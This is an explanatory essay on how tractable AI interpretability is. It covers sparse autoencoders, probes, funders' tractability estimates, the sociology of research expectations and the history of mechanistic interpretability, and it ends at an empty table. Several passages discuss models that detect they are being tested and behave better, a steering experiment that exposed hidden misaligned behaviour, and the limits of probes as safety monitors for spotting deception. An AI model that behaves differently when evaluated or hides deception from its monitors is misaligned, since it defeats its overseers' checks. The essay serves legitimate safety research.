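# Expectations about whether AI interpretability can succeed, and how they steer research

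## What does it mean to call interpretability tractable?

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained AI model produces its behaviour. Its best-known branch, mechanistic interpretability, studies a model's internal representations and computations rather than only comparing inputs with outputs. Researchers disagree, sometimes sharply, about how far this work can get. The disagreement matters in practice because laboratories, funders and people starting their careers choose what to work on partly by what they expect to succeed. Tractability is the usual word for what they are estimating, which is how much progress extra work would make toward a stated goal by a stated date. In conversation people tend to leave out both the goal and the date, which causes a good deal of the confusion.

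### What is inside a trained network

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of a very large set of numbers (its parameters) and a fixed recipe for combining them with an input. Engineers choose the layout, the data and a training procedure, but they don't write the parameters by hand. The procedure repeatedly adjusts the parameters towards values that give better outputs. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

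Anyone who has a model's files can read every parameter, record every intermediate value and change any of them to see what happens, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. The model is still opaque because this access doesn't provide a description at a level that a person can use. A list of ten billion multiplications correctly describes how a model reached an answer, but it doesn't explain much.

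Dario Amodei (2025), in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, argues that the lack of a usable description keeps AI out of high-stakes financial and safety-critical work, because developers can't fully set the limits on a model's behaviour. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, adds that developers can currently find jailbreaks, the prompts that trick a model past its restrictions, only by trial, but that seeing the model's internals might let them block the whole class. Behavioural tests can also mislead, because a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better as a result.

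That recognition can serve as a running example. Suppose a language model has an internal signal for "this text looks like a test". How would a researcher find it?

The obvious place to look is a neuron, a single unit of the network that outputs one number, its activation, for each piece of text. The search would end if researchers found a neuron whose activation was high on exam questions and staged scenarios and near zero on everything else, and if forcing that activation up or down changed the model's behavior.

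Individual neurons are often hard to interpret because they appear to respond to several unrelated things. A neuron that responds to exam questions, for example, may also respond to cake recipes and Korean street addresses. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and we can't tell from a high activation alone whether the model has detected a test or a recipe.

So researchers moved from studying neurons to studying features. A feature is a property of the input that a model represents internally, in this case "looks like a test", and the representation can be a pattern across many neurons. The activations of a layer with *d* neurons are a list of *d* numbers, or a point in *d*-dimensional space. A feature is often, but not always, a direction in that space, and the further the point lies along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present.

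One hypothesis for why a network would mix things up like this is superposition, in which networks store more features than they have neurons by overlapping them. A toy case has two neurons and three features, "test", "recipe" and "address", whose directions sit 120 degrees apart. When only "test" is present, the reading along its own direction is 1 and the reading along each of the other two is −0.5, so a network that ignores negative readings gets the right answer. When two features are present, the reading for each falls to 0.5, and when all three are present, every reading is zero. Superposition therefore works well only if most features are absent most of the time. Barez and colleagues stress that it is still a hypothesis for large language models, since polysemantic neurons can arise in other ways.

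A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the overlap. It is a second network, trained to rewrite the model's activations as a few active features out of many. From the activations *h* it makes a much longer list *z*, mostly zeros, and from *z* it builds a reconstruction *ĥ*. In the standard version, training minimises

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

that is, the reconstruction error plus a penalty, of adjustable weight λ, on the total size of the entries in *z*. One entry might turn out to be high on tests and nowhere else, and the researcher would have found the signal without looking for it in particular. Someone still has to work out what each entry stands for, usually by reading the texts that switch it on.

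With a probe, the researcher instead chooses the property first. The researcher collects texts that are tests and texts that aren't, records the model's activations on both, and trains a simple classifier to tell them apart. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how probes began as diagnostic tools and have since become safety monitors. They need little extra computation because they reuse what the model has already computed. According to *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), a probe can score every token (a word or piece of a word) while the model is still writing. On its own, a probe can show that the activations contain information about the property, but not that the model uses it.

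A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activations while it runs. Subtracting a vector for "this looks like a test" should make the model behave more as it would outside a test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Google DeepMind's interpretability team, 2025) reports that Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found a 0% rate of misaligned behaviour, which looked too good. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a vector for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to roughly 8%. They had made the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs, which the field had spent years on, did no better.

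### Three goals with one name

What would count as success with the test signal? It depends on whom you ask, and the answers differ by more than degree.

Some researchers pursue ambitious interpretability, which aims for a complete or nearly complete account of the model. This would mean finding the test signal, showing how the model computes it and what it affects, and showing that no other part of the network does the same job. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) describes ways to measure progress towards that goal. One check replaces the model's real activations with activations predicted from the explanation and tests whether the model performs as well as before. Another disables everything outside the proposed circuit (the sub-network thought to produce the behaviour) and tests whether the behaviour remains. Gao, who works at OpenAI, writes that every existing technique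 scores exactly zero on the strictest measures the field can devise, so researchers use looser ones and plan to tighten them.

Reliable detection of dangerous misbehaviour is a different goal. It requires a tool that will almost always catch a model deceiving its operators, rather than an account of everything in the model. Interpretability appeals here because a capable deceiver can say whatever its examiners hope to hear, but faking its own internal processing looks much harder. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind used to find this argument persuasive. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025), Nanda objects that the argument holds tests of a model's outward behaviour to a standard that interpretability doesn't meet either. Failing to find a deception circuit doesn't show that there is none, and it is unclear whether researchers would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99%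 of the model before they could rely on a search that found nothing. One commenter on the post estimated that existing explanations captured at most 20 to 50% of even the tiny parts of a model that they set out to explain.

Interpretability can also be called tractable if it produces useful partial tools. This is the aim of pragmatic interpretability, which applies incomplete understanding to present safety problems and judges it by results. In the Sonnet 4.5 episode, the leading example, Anthropic's researchers repaired a broken safety evaluation with only a rough understanding of what was happening inside the model. A new tool has to beat a baseline, the simplest existing method. Nanda told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that also publishes interviews, that he had become "a big convert" to probes as a simple, boring technique that works. Even so, the problem is not solved.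 *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* lists obstacles that still keep probes from wide adoption, including the overhead of scoring every token and the difficulty of distinguishing defensive from offensive hacking.

"Interpretability is tractable" can therefore be true of partial tools and false of reliable detection at the same time. Even many partial tools together may not add up to a guarantee. A monitor that catches nine bad actions in ten would be well worth having, but Nanda tentatively offers 99.9% as the figure for "highly reliable", and this monitor would miss a hundred times as many bad actions as that standard allows. Several such monitors would close the gap only if they failed on different occasions, and a model that hid its intentions well from one reading of its activations might also hide them from the others.

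### Possible, achievable, worth doing

Two people who agree on a goal for interpretability can still misunderstand each other, because "tractable" can mean at least three things: that the goal is possible in principle, that the field can reach it by some date, or that it is worth an additional researcher's time.

Doubts about whether interpretability is possible mostly concern model size. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* suggests that a terabyte-sized model may not compress into an explanation short enough for people to grasp. Chris Olah, one of the founders of mechanistic interpretability, offers biology as a counterexample in the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*. Cells are hard to understand, but nobody infers that understanding them is impossible. Between easy and impossible, there are things that are "merely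 extremely difficult". Olah proposes understanding small portions of a network rigorously and expanding from there.

The biology comparison seems a fair answer to the worry about compression, since no single biologist knows all of biology either. It is a weaker answer to a commenter's argument under Gao's post that answering even one question about a model with certainty requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model would change the answer, which takes knowledge of the whole model. That is a problem for anyone who wants guarantees, but a good explanation of most of what a model does doesn't require that certainty.

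Whether interpretability can succeed is a separate question from when it will, because success could come too late to help. Google DeepMind's team want their work to be useful within about ten years, and they put particular weight on the next two to five in case artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work) comes that soon. Any dated forecast for interpretability also depends partly on how soon AI can do the research. A commenter sympathetic to Gao wanted "promising" to mean that an agenda could produce useful results given ten years of effort, "plus maybe lots of AI labour". Nanda's pessimism about reliability covers research by humans, and Nanda says the effect of huge numbers of AI researchers is too strange to reason about well.

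Whether a line of interpretability work deserves another researcher depends on what that person would add to the existing effort. Google DeepMind's team can't rule out that reverse-engineering whole models would succeed with enough time and investment, and they don't ask anyone to stop. They claim that an additional researcher is more likely to have an impact by working on proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for goals nobody can test yet. Gao, on the other side of what became an open split between teams, concedes that full understanding "might not even be possible" but still recommends pursuing it because the benefit would be so large. Nanda argues that high reliability is probably out of reach, but still wants people to fund and do the work.

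So one side advises most newcomers against pursuing the goal while granting that it may be possible, and the other advises going ahead while granting that it may be impossible. Each position is internally consistent. A quotation in which a well-known researcher doubts that full understanding is possible is therefore poor evidence of what that researcher thinks people should work on.

### The funders' formula

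Marginal questions have a standard formula, at least among funders associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Holden Karnofsky devised the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, a grant-making project that became Open Philanthropy and is now Coefficient Giving. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives the quantitative version, under the names scale, solvability and neglectedness. The factors are:

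- importance = good done ÷ % of the problem solved
- tractability = % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources
- neglectedness = % increase in resources ÷ extra researcher (or dollar)

Multiplying the three factors gives the good done per extra researcher, because "% of the problem solved" and "% increase in resources" each appear once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so they cancel.

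People usually use the framework to compare whole causes, such as malaria and climate change, but 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* applies the same steps to projects within one area. There, tractability tends to matter most. *Importance, Neglectedness, Tractability (Effective Altruism Definitions Sequence)* observes that importance usually settles which cause people support, whereas disagreements about strategy within a cause tend to depend on tractability and "can get vicious". Neglectedness can be estimated by counting researchers, but 80,000 Hours calls solvability, its term for tractability, typically the hardest factor to score because scoring it means predicting the future.

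One way to score tractability is to estimate what share of the remaining problem a doubling of effort would solve, on a scale of 100%, 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%. A 10% chance of solving the whole problem counts the same as certainly solving a tenth of it, so a field's score directly reflects how likely the scorer thinks it is to succeed.

These invented figures show how much depends on the estimate of tractability. Suppose a full account of how models work is worth 1,000 units of good and has 50 people working on it, while monitoring tools are worth 200 units and have 100 people. Doubling the effort on monitoring would solve half the problem. An optimist thinks doubling the effort on the full account would solve 10% of that problem, while a pessimist thinks it would solve 1%.

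| Agenda (invented numbers) | Importance: good per 1% solved | Tractability: % solved per 1% more resources | Neglectedness: % more resources per extra researcher | Good per extra researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full account, optimist | 10 | 0.10 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Monitoring tools | 2 | 0.50 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Full account, pessimist | 10 | 0.01 | 2 | 0.2 |

The next researcher does twice as much good on complete understanding as on monitoring if the optimist's estimate is right, but only a fifth as much if the pessimist's is. The two estimates are neighbouring steps on the scale, and nothing else differs between the calculations. The ranking flips when doubling the effort on complete understanding would solve 5% of the problem, and it is hard to think of evidence available today that would let a funder judge whether the true figure is 3% or 8%.

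Pessimism also partly offsets its own effect in this formula. If the low estimate drove people away until only five were working on the full account, one more would be a 20% increase instead of 2%, and the pessimist's product would rise from 0.2 to 2.0, back above the product for monitoring. 80,000 Hours describes research on ageing in a similar way, as a huge problem that few institutes work on, partly because many scientists think it is very hard. But neglect is a good sign only when others are staying away for bad reasons, and the formula doesn't distinguish bad reasons from good ones.

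Tractability also depends on how a problem is defined. 80,000 Hours warns that narrowly defined problems tend to score higher than broad ones, and that a motivated person could make a problem look more or less pressing by redefining it. "Detect one known kind of misuse with a probe" will nearly always look more tractable than "understand neural networks", and some of that difference comes only from how narrowly each problem is defined.

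The calculation above also treats each per cent of the problem as worth the same, which is a difficulty specifically for goals like ruling out hidden deception. If a full account is valuable mostly because it would let researchers say that nothing dangerous remains, the first 90% may be worth little until the rest is done, and a 10% chance of finishing is worth far more than the certainty of getting a tenth of the way.

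## How do research communities come to expect success?

A funder who has to guess how tractable a research problem is usually has little to go on except what people in and around the field seem to believe, and those people are partly watching one another. Since the 1990s, the sociology of expectations, a small branch of science and technology studies (the social science of how research gets done), has studied where such beliefs come from and what effects they have. An expectation in this sense is a shared belief about what a line of research will achieve, which people use openly in grant applications, investment decisions and career advice.

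The central claim is that expectations are performative, meaning that stating one changes what happens next. Nerlich (2017) explains that when people portray a future in a certain way, they prompt actions, such as investments, that bring that future closer. But Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, insist on separating talk about the future from what then happens, since many enthusiastically announced futures never arrived. People can fund a laboratory because they expect it to succeed, whether or not what it is looking for exists.

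### From promise to requirement

The Dutch innovation scholars Harro van Lente and Arie Rip developed the best-known account of how an expectation gains influence. A technological promise can "mobilise attention, guide efforts and legitimate actions", van Lente wrote in *Forceful Futures* (2000), and it does so in stages.

First, somebody makes a promise, often a vague one, such as that a new material could make clean water far cheaper. Once the promise circulates, others in related areas have to decide how to respond, and ignoring it is risky if their rivals don't. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a firm thinks the promise has a one-in-ten chance of coming true, that being left behind if it does would cost the firm €20 million, and that a €1 million research programme would let it keep up. Staying out has an expected cost of €2 million, so the firm starts the programme even though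 it thinks the promise will probably fail. Its competitors can see the programme but not the firm's estimate, and some of them will raise their own estimates.

When enough organisations hedge in this way, the promise becomes a shared agenda, with conferences, funding calls and an agreed list of problems. People then start to treat what the technology could do as a requirement, and judge projects by whether they deliver it. *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy* (Borup and Konrad, 2004) describes how a vague picture of a possible world leads to specific functions, which define a protected space, meaning a funded project that doesn't yet have to prove itself in use. Results from the project feed the next round of promises. Over several rounds the gap between the promise and the working technology may shrink, although Borup and Konrad add that this doesn't always happen.

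Computer chips illustrate the last stage. In 1965 Gordon Moore extrapolated from a few data points that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling. By the 1990s the industry was publishing roadmaps of what each part of the manufacturing process had to achieve, and by which year, for the doubling to continue. A manufacturer that expected its rivals to keep to the schedule had to keep to it too.

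Van Lente and Rip studied membrane technology. Membranes that let some molecules through and hold others back had long been used separately in desalination, kidney dialysis, the dairy industry and elsewhere. In van Lente and Rip's account, people began to talk about "membrane technology" as a single emerging technology with one large promise before it was a field. Researchers, companies and officials then organised themselves around the label, which created the field. Van Lente found something similar on a smaller scale inside the chemicals company AKZO, where expectations set the agenda of a research project and also shielded it. Nanotechnology later grew in much the same way. Borup and Konrad call it an umbrella term that gathered existing work in materials physics, chemistry and biochemistry, and they report that some scientists found the term limiting as well as useful.

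The membrane case shows that a field can form this way, but because this field did form, the case can't show how often a promise stalls at the first or second stage. Membranes turned out to be very good at desalination, but the early conferences and programmes would presumably have looked much the same if they hadn't. The existence of a funded agenda is therefore weak evidence that its founding promise is sound.

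If the mechanism van Lente and Rip describe operates in a young field, early statements should be broad and later ones should be about milestones. At some point, people should begin to count a milestone as progress towards the original promise without retesting the link between the two. If researchers instead keep revisiting and revising the founding argument as they reach milestones, the mechanism is weaker in that field than van Lente and Rip's account suggests.

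### Do-able problems and bandwagons

A research agenda has to become work that a particular person can do on an ordinary day. The sociologist Joan Fujimura studied this step in American cancer research in the 1980s and called the problems researchers look for "do-able."

According to Fujimura, a problem is do-able when work at three levels fits together. The experiment has to be feasible, meaning that the technique works and someone can finish the tasks in a reasonable time. It has to suit the laboratory's equipment, skills and budget, and its students' need for results. And people outside the laboratory, such as funders, journals and companies, have to want the answer. Much of a senior scientist's job is adjusting the three levels until they fit, perhaps by narrowing the question so that an existing instrument can answer it, or by describing the same experiment to a funder in terms of a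 disease. An important problem can still fail at one of these levels, and then few people will work on it, even if they say it is important.

Do-ability concerns only whether the next project will succeed, but it is easy to confuse with tractability. A field could keep finding do-able problems and hardly move towards its goal. Its researchers might still feel they were making steady progress, because each project did succeed.

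Fujimura used the idea to explain a large shift in cancer research. Researchers had studied cancer through many separate lines of work, on topics such as viruses, chemical carcinogens and cell growth. In the late 1970s and 1980s, many laboratories converged on oncogenes, normal genes that can drive cancer when they mutate or become overactive. Fujimura attributes the convergence to a "standard package" of a theory and a set of methods. The oncogene theory let researchers from different traditions restate their old questions in common terms. Recombinant DNA methods, used to cut, join and copy genes, had become routine enough that a laboratory could learn them from manuals and buy many of the materials. Together, the theory and methods made new problems do-able for people who hadn't been molecular biologists.

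The result was what Fujimura calls a scientific bandwagon, in which large numbers of people, laboratories and organisations commit their resources to one approach. A bandwagon is self-reinforcing because more users mean cheaper materials, more trained students and more reviewers who understand the method, which makes the next project easier to do with that approach than with any other.

Such a rush can happen without anyone being gullible or the theory being wrong. Oncogenes are real, and drugs that act on their products now treat several cancers. Fujimura's point is that the rush mostly shows that the package was easy to adopt and fitted many people's existing commitments. If the idea carries over to other young fields, the number of papers should follow the availability of standard tools more closely than the importance of the questions. Newcomers should also crowd into a method soon after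 somebody makes it easy to use, before there is much evidence on whether it answers the question that attracted them. A field in which people took up awkward, expensive methods because they needed them to answer the founding question would be evidence against the idea.

### Who is most certain?

In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998) proposes that uncertainty about a technology is lowest among people who are committed to it but don't produce the knowledge about it themselves, such as programme managers and users. The people who run the tests are quite uncertain, because they know how much patching and judgement went into each result. Uncertainty is also higher among outsiders who reject the technology or back a competitor. Plotted against distance from the place where the knowledge is made, uncertainty therefore dips in the middle, forming the trough. MacKenzie calls it an oversimplification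 to assume that confidence is highest among those who build a technology and falls with distance.

The idea of the certainty trough grew out of MacKenzie's research on the accuracy of nuclear missiles. Nobody had ever fired one over the route it would take in a war, so every accuracy figure was inferred from test ranges. *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), a reading group's notes on that work, gives Barry Goldwater, the 1964 presidential candidate, as an example of someone on the far side of the trough. Goldwater was a long-standing sceptic about missiles and made their supposed accuracy a campaign issue. He was also an outsider with a rival technology to defend, because he championed manned bombers.

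Brown and Michael found a similar spread of doubt when they interviewed people involved in xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs and tissues into humans. Those closest to the laboratory work were the most aware of its uncertainties. But Brown and Michael amended the idea of the trough in two ways. First, scientists play more than one part. A researcher who is doubtful at the bench may be emphatic in front of investors, because there the researcher is a user of the knowledge and needs it to attract money. Second, the trough changes over time. Many of the same people had been confident ten years earlier, but far fewer were by the time of the interviews.

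The evidence for the trough is qualitative. MacKenzie presents the curve as a schematic summary of several pieces of research, so its distances and heights aren't measurements. Its left-hand side also rests on a questionable assumption, that producers are the best judges of their own product. People who build climate models have spent years on them and also use them, and a meteorologist who works mainly with observations may notice a model's errors sooner. Working closely with a method can make people more cautious about it or more attached to it, and the trough alone doesn't show which effect will be stronger.

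The idea suggests that the results of an opinion survey in a young field will depend on who is asked and who will hear the answers. Funders, students choosing a speciality and researchers in neighbouring fields who hope to use the results should sound surer than the people running the experiments. The experimenters should in turn sound surer in a fundraising document than in a conversation with colleagues. It would count against the idea if the method's inventors were its most confident supporters in private as well as in public.

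### Arguing from earlier promises

Most fields that make promises have neighbouring fields that made promises before them, and people remember those earlier promises. Brown and Michael mainly study how people use these memories. They call recollecting how the future once looked "retrospecting prospects", and using that recollection to argue about a new future "prospecting retrospects". The distinction is useful because their interviewees mostly agreed on the first and disagreed on the second.

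In the early 1990s, new techniques for transferring genes revived the old idea of transplanting animal organs into people. Researchers hoped to give pig tissue some of the markers of the human immune system, so that the recipient's body wouldn't immediately attack it, a reaction called hyperacute rejection. A leading British company expected clinical trials in 1996. The interviewees recalled that many people had believed everything would be easy once hyperacute rejection was overcome, and that researchers then discovered further immune barriers. According to one regulator, the original expectation still shaped the oversight body, which had a transplant surgeon but no neurologists because everybody had assumed that the field would be about whole organs and not cells for the brain.

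Brown and Michael then asked whether the same thing would happen with embryonic stem cells, the great hope at the time. A kidney surgeon with experience of xenotransplantation research thought it would not, arguing that putting a pig's kidney into a person goes against basic biology, while growing human cells does not. A researcher at the Roslin Institute, where Dolly the sheep was cloned, expected stem cells to hit the "same brick walls", citing gene therapy and the pressure to exaggerate when raising money.

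The surgeon and the Roslin researcher drew opposite conclusions from the same failure. The surgeon blamed the technology, so he saw no lesson for a different one, while the Roslin researcher blamed the way biomedical research raises money, which would make the failure relevant to nearly all biomedical research. In statistical terms, they disagreed about the reference class, the set of similar past cases used to estimate a new one, and the xenotransplantation case alone can't settle that. Brown and Michael add that neither speaker was a detached observer, since predicting brick walls discourages potential allies of stem cell research and explaining why the walls won't be there helps recruit them.

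Later events complicate the lesson people drew from xenotransplantation, and show that a memory of disappointment can become outdated just as a promise can. In 2022 surgeons transplanted a heart from a gene-edited pig into a living patient, and kidney transplants followed two years later. The Roslin researcher had allowed for a second phase, with new people and sturdier techniques, but several other interviewees spoke as though the matter was closed.

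Brown and Michael's interviews suggest that people who do the primary research are more willing to generalise from one field's disappointment to another's, while prospective users are more willing to treat the new field as an exception. They describe their material as a small snapshot, and with so few speakers the pattern could easily come from who happened to be in the sample. When someone in any young field cites or dismisses an earlier failure, a useful test is whether they give a reason why the old case does or doesn't resemble the new one, ideally one they would have accepted before knowing how the old case ended.

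### Does hype follow a curve?

Since 1995, the consulting firm Gartner has promoted a much more definite model, the hype cycle. In this model, expectations for a new technology rise quickly to a peak, fall sharply into a "trough of disillusionment" (unrelated to MacKenzie's trough), and then climb slowly to a plateau as people learn what the technology is good for. The curve is popular partly because it is consoling. If it held generally, a slump would be a sign that useful results were coming.

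Gartner's hype cycle doesn't hold generally. In 2016, the venture capitalist Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's yearly charts of emerging technologies and found that only a handful of more than 200 technologies had moved along the curve in anything like the expected order. Dozens appeared for only a single year. Van Lente, Charlotte Spitters and Alexander Peine compared the hypes around internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors and found that their shapes differed a great deal.

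Borup and Konrad use a looser notion, the hype-disappointment cycle, in which expectations can build up for a while and then more or less suddenly lose their power to coordinate people. Expectations may then grow back with nearly the same content, return in an altered form, or collapse again. They also think that the dynamics depend on the domain. When they wrote, nanotechnology relied on revolutionary promises from scientists. Energy had whole departments of professional forecasters, and its expectations included threats as well as hopes, so there is no particular reason to expect one curve to fit both fields.

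A technology may not have a single position on the curve. Brown and Michael note that while xenotransplantation stalled as a treatment, parts of it found a settled use in basic immunology research. Their more basic objection is that the story of optimism followed by obstruction, with or without a later recovery, is circular. People judge that a technology is at an early stage because expectations are high, and then explain the high expectations by the early stage. The story can't be used to forecast anything until somebody measures maturity separately from expectations, for instance by counting what the technology can reliably do.

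For a young field, this literature supports only the prediction that disappointment is likely at some point if early promises were large. The shape of the curve doesn't show when the disappointment will come, how deep it will be or whether the field will recover. Claims such as "this is just the trough" or "the bubble has burst" therefore need evidence about the work itself.

### Can a field start without inflated promises?

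Several of the sociologists would object to reading all this as a list of errors. Researchers need money, people and permission before they have results, so they can offer only a promise in exchange. Joly and Le Renard (2021), in *The past futures of techno-scientific promises*, treat promises as instruments that help new technologies emerge by making them appear necessary. Brown (2003), in *Hope Against Hype*, goes further and calls hype indispensable to shaping technology, because advocates of rival futures compete for the same allies and a modest vision may go unheard.

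The objection is right about promises but less convincing about exaggerated ones. A field can honestly claim a one-in-ten chance of producing something enormously valuable, and a funder who multiplies the chance by the value, as the tractability framework recommends, may well fund it. Exaggeration becomes necessary when funders won't support a one-in-ten chance, or when competitors already claim nine in ten. The person who exaggerates in that situation needn't be making a mistake, but anyone who takes the promise at face value is. Outsiders have trouble correcting for the exaggeration because they don't know how much each speaker has added.

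Those who gain from a promise are often not those harmed when it fails. Brown and Michael observe that entrepreneurs can profit from an early rise in share value and leave for the next field before the long-term promise is due to be met. Brown's example is deCODE, which gained commercial access to Icelanders' genetic data. Many Icelanders bought its shares with their government's encouragement, and after the company listed on the stock market, the price fell to less than a tenth of its original value. In xenotransplantation, forecasts of benefit helped to justify some of the most severe experiments on primates that British law allowed. One member of the regulatory body thought that the field had grossly overestimated those benefits.

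Brown also takes from van Lente an explanation of why expectations tend to collapse rather than gradually decline. As problems accumulate, a technology's advocates have to do more to reassure their backers, so public confidence holds or even rises while private doubt grows. Eventually the advocates can't keep this up, and support disappears at once. British xenotransplantation roughly followed this pattern. The pharmaceutical company Novartis withdrew its funding from the British firm Imutran almost overnight, just as leaked reports alleged that negative findings had been concealed. If the explanation is right, a young field's public statements should be least informative shortly before a reversal, and records should later show that insiders had doubts well before it. A slow decline in public confidence that matched the results would be evidence against the explanation.

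In a discussion group that Brown and Michael held with people who have Parkinson's disease, one participant who had been through several rounds of false hope suggested that scientists publish in medical journals as usual but hold back wider announcements until a treatment was 12 to 18 months from use. That would have spared the group a lot of disappointment, but researchers whose work is ten years from any use would have very little to tell the public, whose support they need.

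## What made interpretability look achievable between 2020 and 2025?

In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, the founders of today's mechanistic interpretability, made three claims that they labelled as speculative: features are the basic units of neural networks, the connections between features form circuits that people can read as algorithms, and similar features and circuits appear in different networks. They modelled the list on three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, and noted that his third was badly wrong. Over the next five years, researchers got results on much larger models, and people in and around the field made larger promises based on those results.

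### Reading an image classifier by hand

Barez and colleagues trace efforts to look inside neural networks back to the 1980s. By the mid-2010s, researchers had found single neurons in text models that tracked quotation marks or brackets. Olah's group, then at OpenAI, proposed to do such work systematically. They studied InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories such as dog breeds, at a time when many researchers doubted that its neurons tracked anything meaningful.

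They worked mostly by patient inspection. To study neurons that seemed to detect curves, they generated images that made each neuron fire as strongly as possible, checked which photographs also made it fire strongly, and rotated those photographs to see whether the neuron for the next angle fired instead. They also read the weights, the numbers that set how strongly one neuron affects another, and found what looked like a procedure for detecting curves. Then they set all the weights by hand to follow that procedure, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals.

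The hand-made version is the essay's best evidence, because it would probably have failed if the researchers had misunderstood the original. But after thousands of hours they had explained a few families of neurons, and they gave no figure for how much of InceptionV1 they understood. They called their evidence that circuits recur across networks anecdotal. Polysemantic neurons were a bigger obstacle. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections. Olah and colleagues suspected that superposition was the cause, partly because of a car-detecting neuron whose interpretation others later disputed, and they hoped someone would find a way to "unfold" the network.

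*Zoom In* also described circuits as surprisingly "tractable and meaningful", but it had shown this only for tiny parts of one network. Researchers still hoped that, with enough effort, they could break claims about a whole model's behaviour down into claims about circuits. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, welcomed the paper as a set of testable claims on which "you might actually be able to build a field". That seems about right, because a newcomer could see what to do next, although nobody knew whether the approach would work on a language model.

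### From neurons to features

Interpretability did not look achievable at first. Some of the group moved to Anthropic and began studying language models. Amodei recalls that the vast majority of neurons in these models turned out to be polysemantic, meaning that each responded to several unrelated concepts. The group tried training models without superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, but that didn't help. A model often predicts better when one neuron stands ambiguously for two concepts than when it represents one clearly and ignores the other.

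*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) got further by training a sparse autoencoder on a model's activations without changing the model itself. It studied about the simplest language model that had the problem, with a single layer of 512 neurons, and decomposed that layer into 4,096 features. One feature responded to Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the text on which the feature was active, and 98% where it was strongly active. No single neuron did anything similar, and switching the feature off made the model worse at predicting Arabic.

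Arabic is an easy case to check, so one author also scored a random sample of features and neurons without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the scorer couldn't guess what it represented. The median feature scored 12, on a scale where the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

To measure coverage, Bricken and colleagues replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, and the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the layer normally provides. A dictionary of 131,072 features raised this to 94.5%. They advised caution about these figures because they expected a long tail of rare features, with each further percentage point needing more of them. They had no automatic measure of a good feature that they trusted more than human judgement, and wrote that to some extent they were "wandering in the dark".

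Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, the announcement for a wider public, said that for the first time the company felt the next main obstacle was "engineering rather than science". For anyone estimating tractability, this was a much bigger claim than the 79% figure, because money and computing power produce engineering progress fairly reliably, whereas nobody knows how much of either it takes to find a missing scientific idea. The technical paper made the milder claim that much of the agenda would now depend on solving a hard scaling problem. But it also listed a barrier that better SAEs wouldn't remove, which was how to get from a vast number of microscopic descriptions to an understanding of the whole model.

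### Thirty-four million features

Eight months later, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) reported in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that the method worked on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model then in use. They trained SAEs on one middle layer of the model, and the largest SAE had about 34 million features. Training loss fell predictably as they used more computation, as one would hope if the remaining problem were engineering.

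The features were also much more abstract than earlier ones. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the SAE was trained only on text. When Anthropic amplified it, the model repeatedly mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations. Other features concerned deception, power-seeking and security flaws in code. Templeton and colleagues warned against reading too much into these, since even following a story about a liar requires some representation of lying.

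The coverage figures were less striking. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in that one layer's activations. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the features were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, which left roughly 12 million live ones. An SAE on a single layer can show which features are present, but not how the model computed them or how it uses them afterward.

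### A flattering measure

The 79% from 2023 is an example of "loss recovered", a measure that many later SAE papers also reported. A language model's loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. Researchers measure the loss of the original model, of the model with the SAE's reconstruction inserted, and of the model with the same activations set to zero. Then

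loss recovered = 1 − (*L*_SAE − *L*_original) ÷ (*L*_zeroed − *L*_original)

Loss recovered is a weak measure because it compares the SAE with a zeroed model. When researchers zero the activations in the middle of a large model, its predictions become almost random, so nearly any reconstruction looks good by comparison. Suppose the loss is 2.0 for the original model, 12 for the zeroed model and 2.2 with the SAE. The SAE adds 0.2 to the loss and zeroing adds 10, so loss recovered is 1 − 0.2/10, or 98%.

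Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research, proposed a different comparison, which is to ask how much training computation would produce a model as bad as the one with the SAE inserted. Loss falls very slowly as computation grows, so a small increase in loss can cancel a great deal of training. To see how much, take a curve with round numbers close to the one DeepMind published for its Chinchilla model in 2022, where *C* is the fraction of the original computation:

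*L* = 1.7 + 0.3 × *C*^(−0.15)

The 1.7 represents the unpredictability of text, which training cannot remove. With all the training computation (*C* = 1), the loss is 2.0. Setting *L* to 2.2 gives *C*^(−0.15) = 0.5/0.3 ≈ 1.67, so *C* ≈ 0.033. The SAE that recovered 98% of the loss therefore reduces the model to the level it would have reached with about a thirtieth of its training computation.

| Loss with SAE inserted (invented) | Loss recovered | Equivalent training computation |
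|---|---|---|
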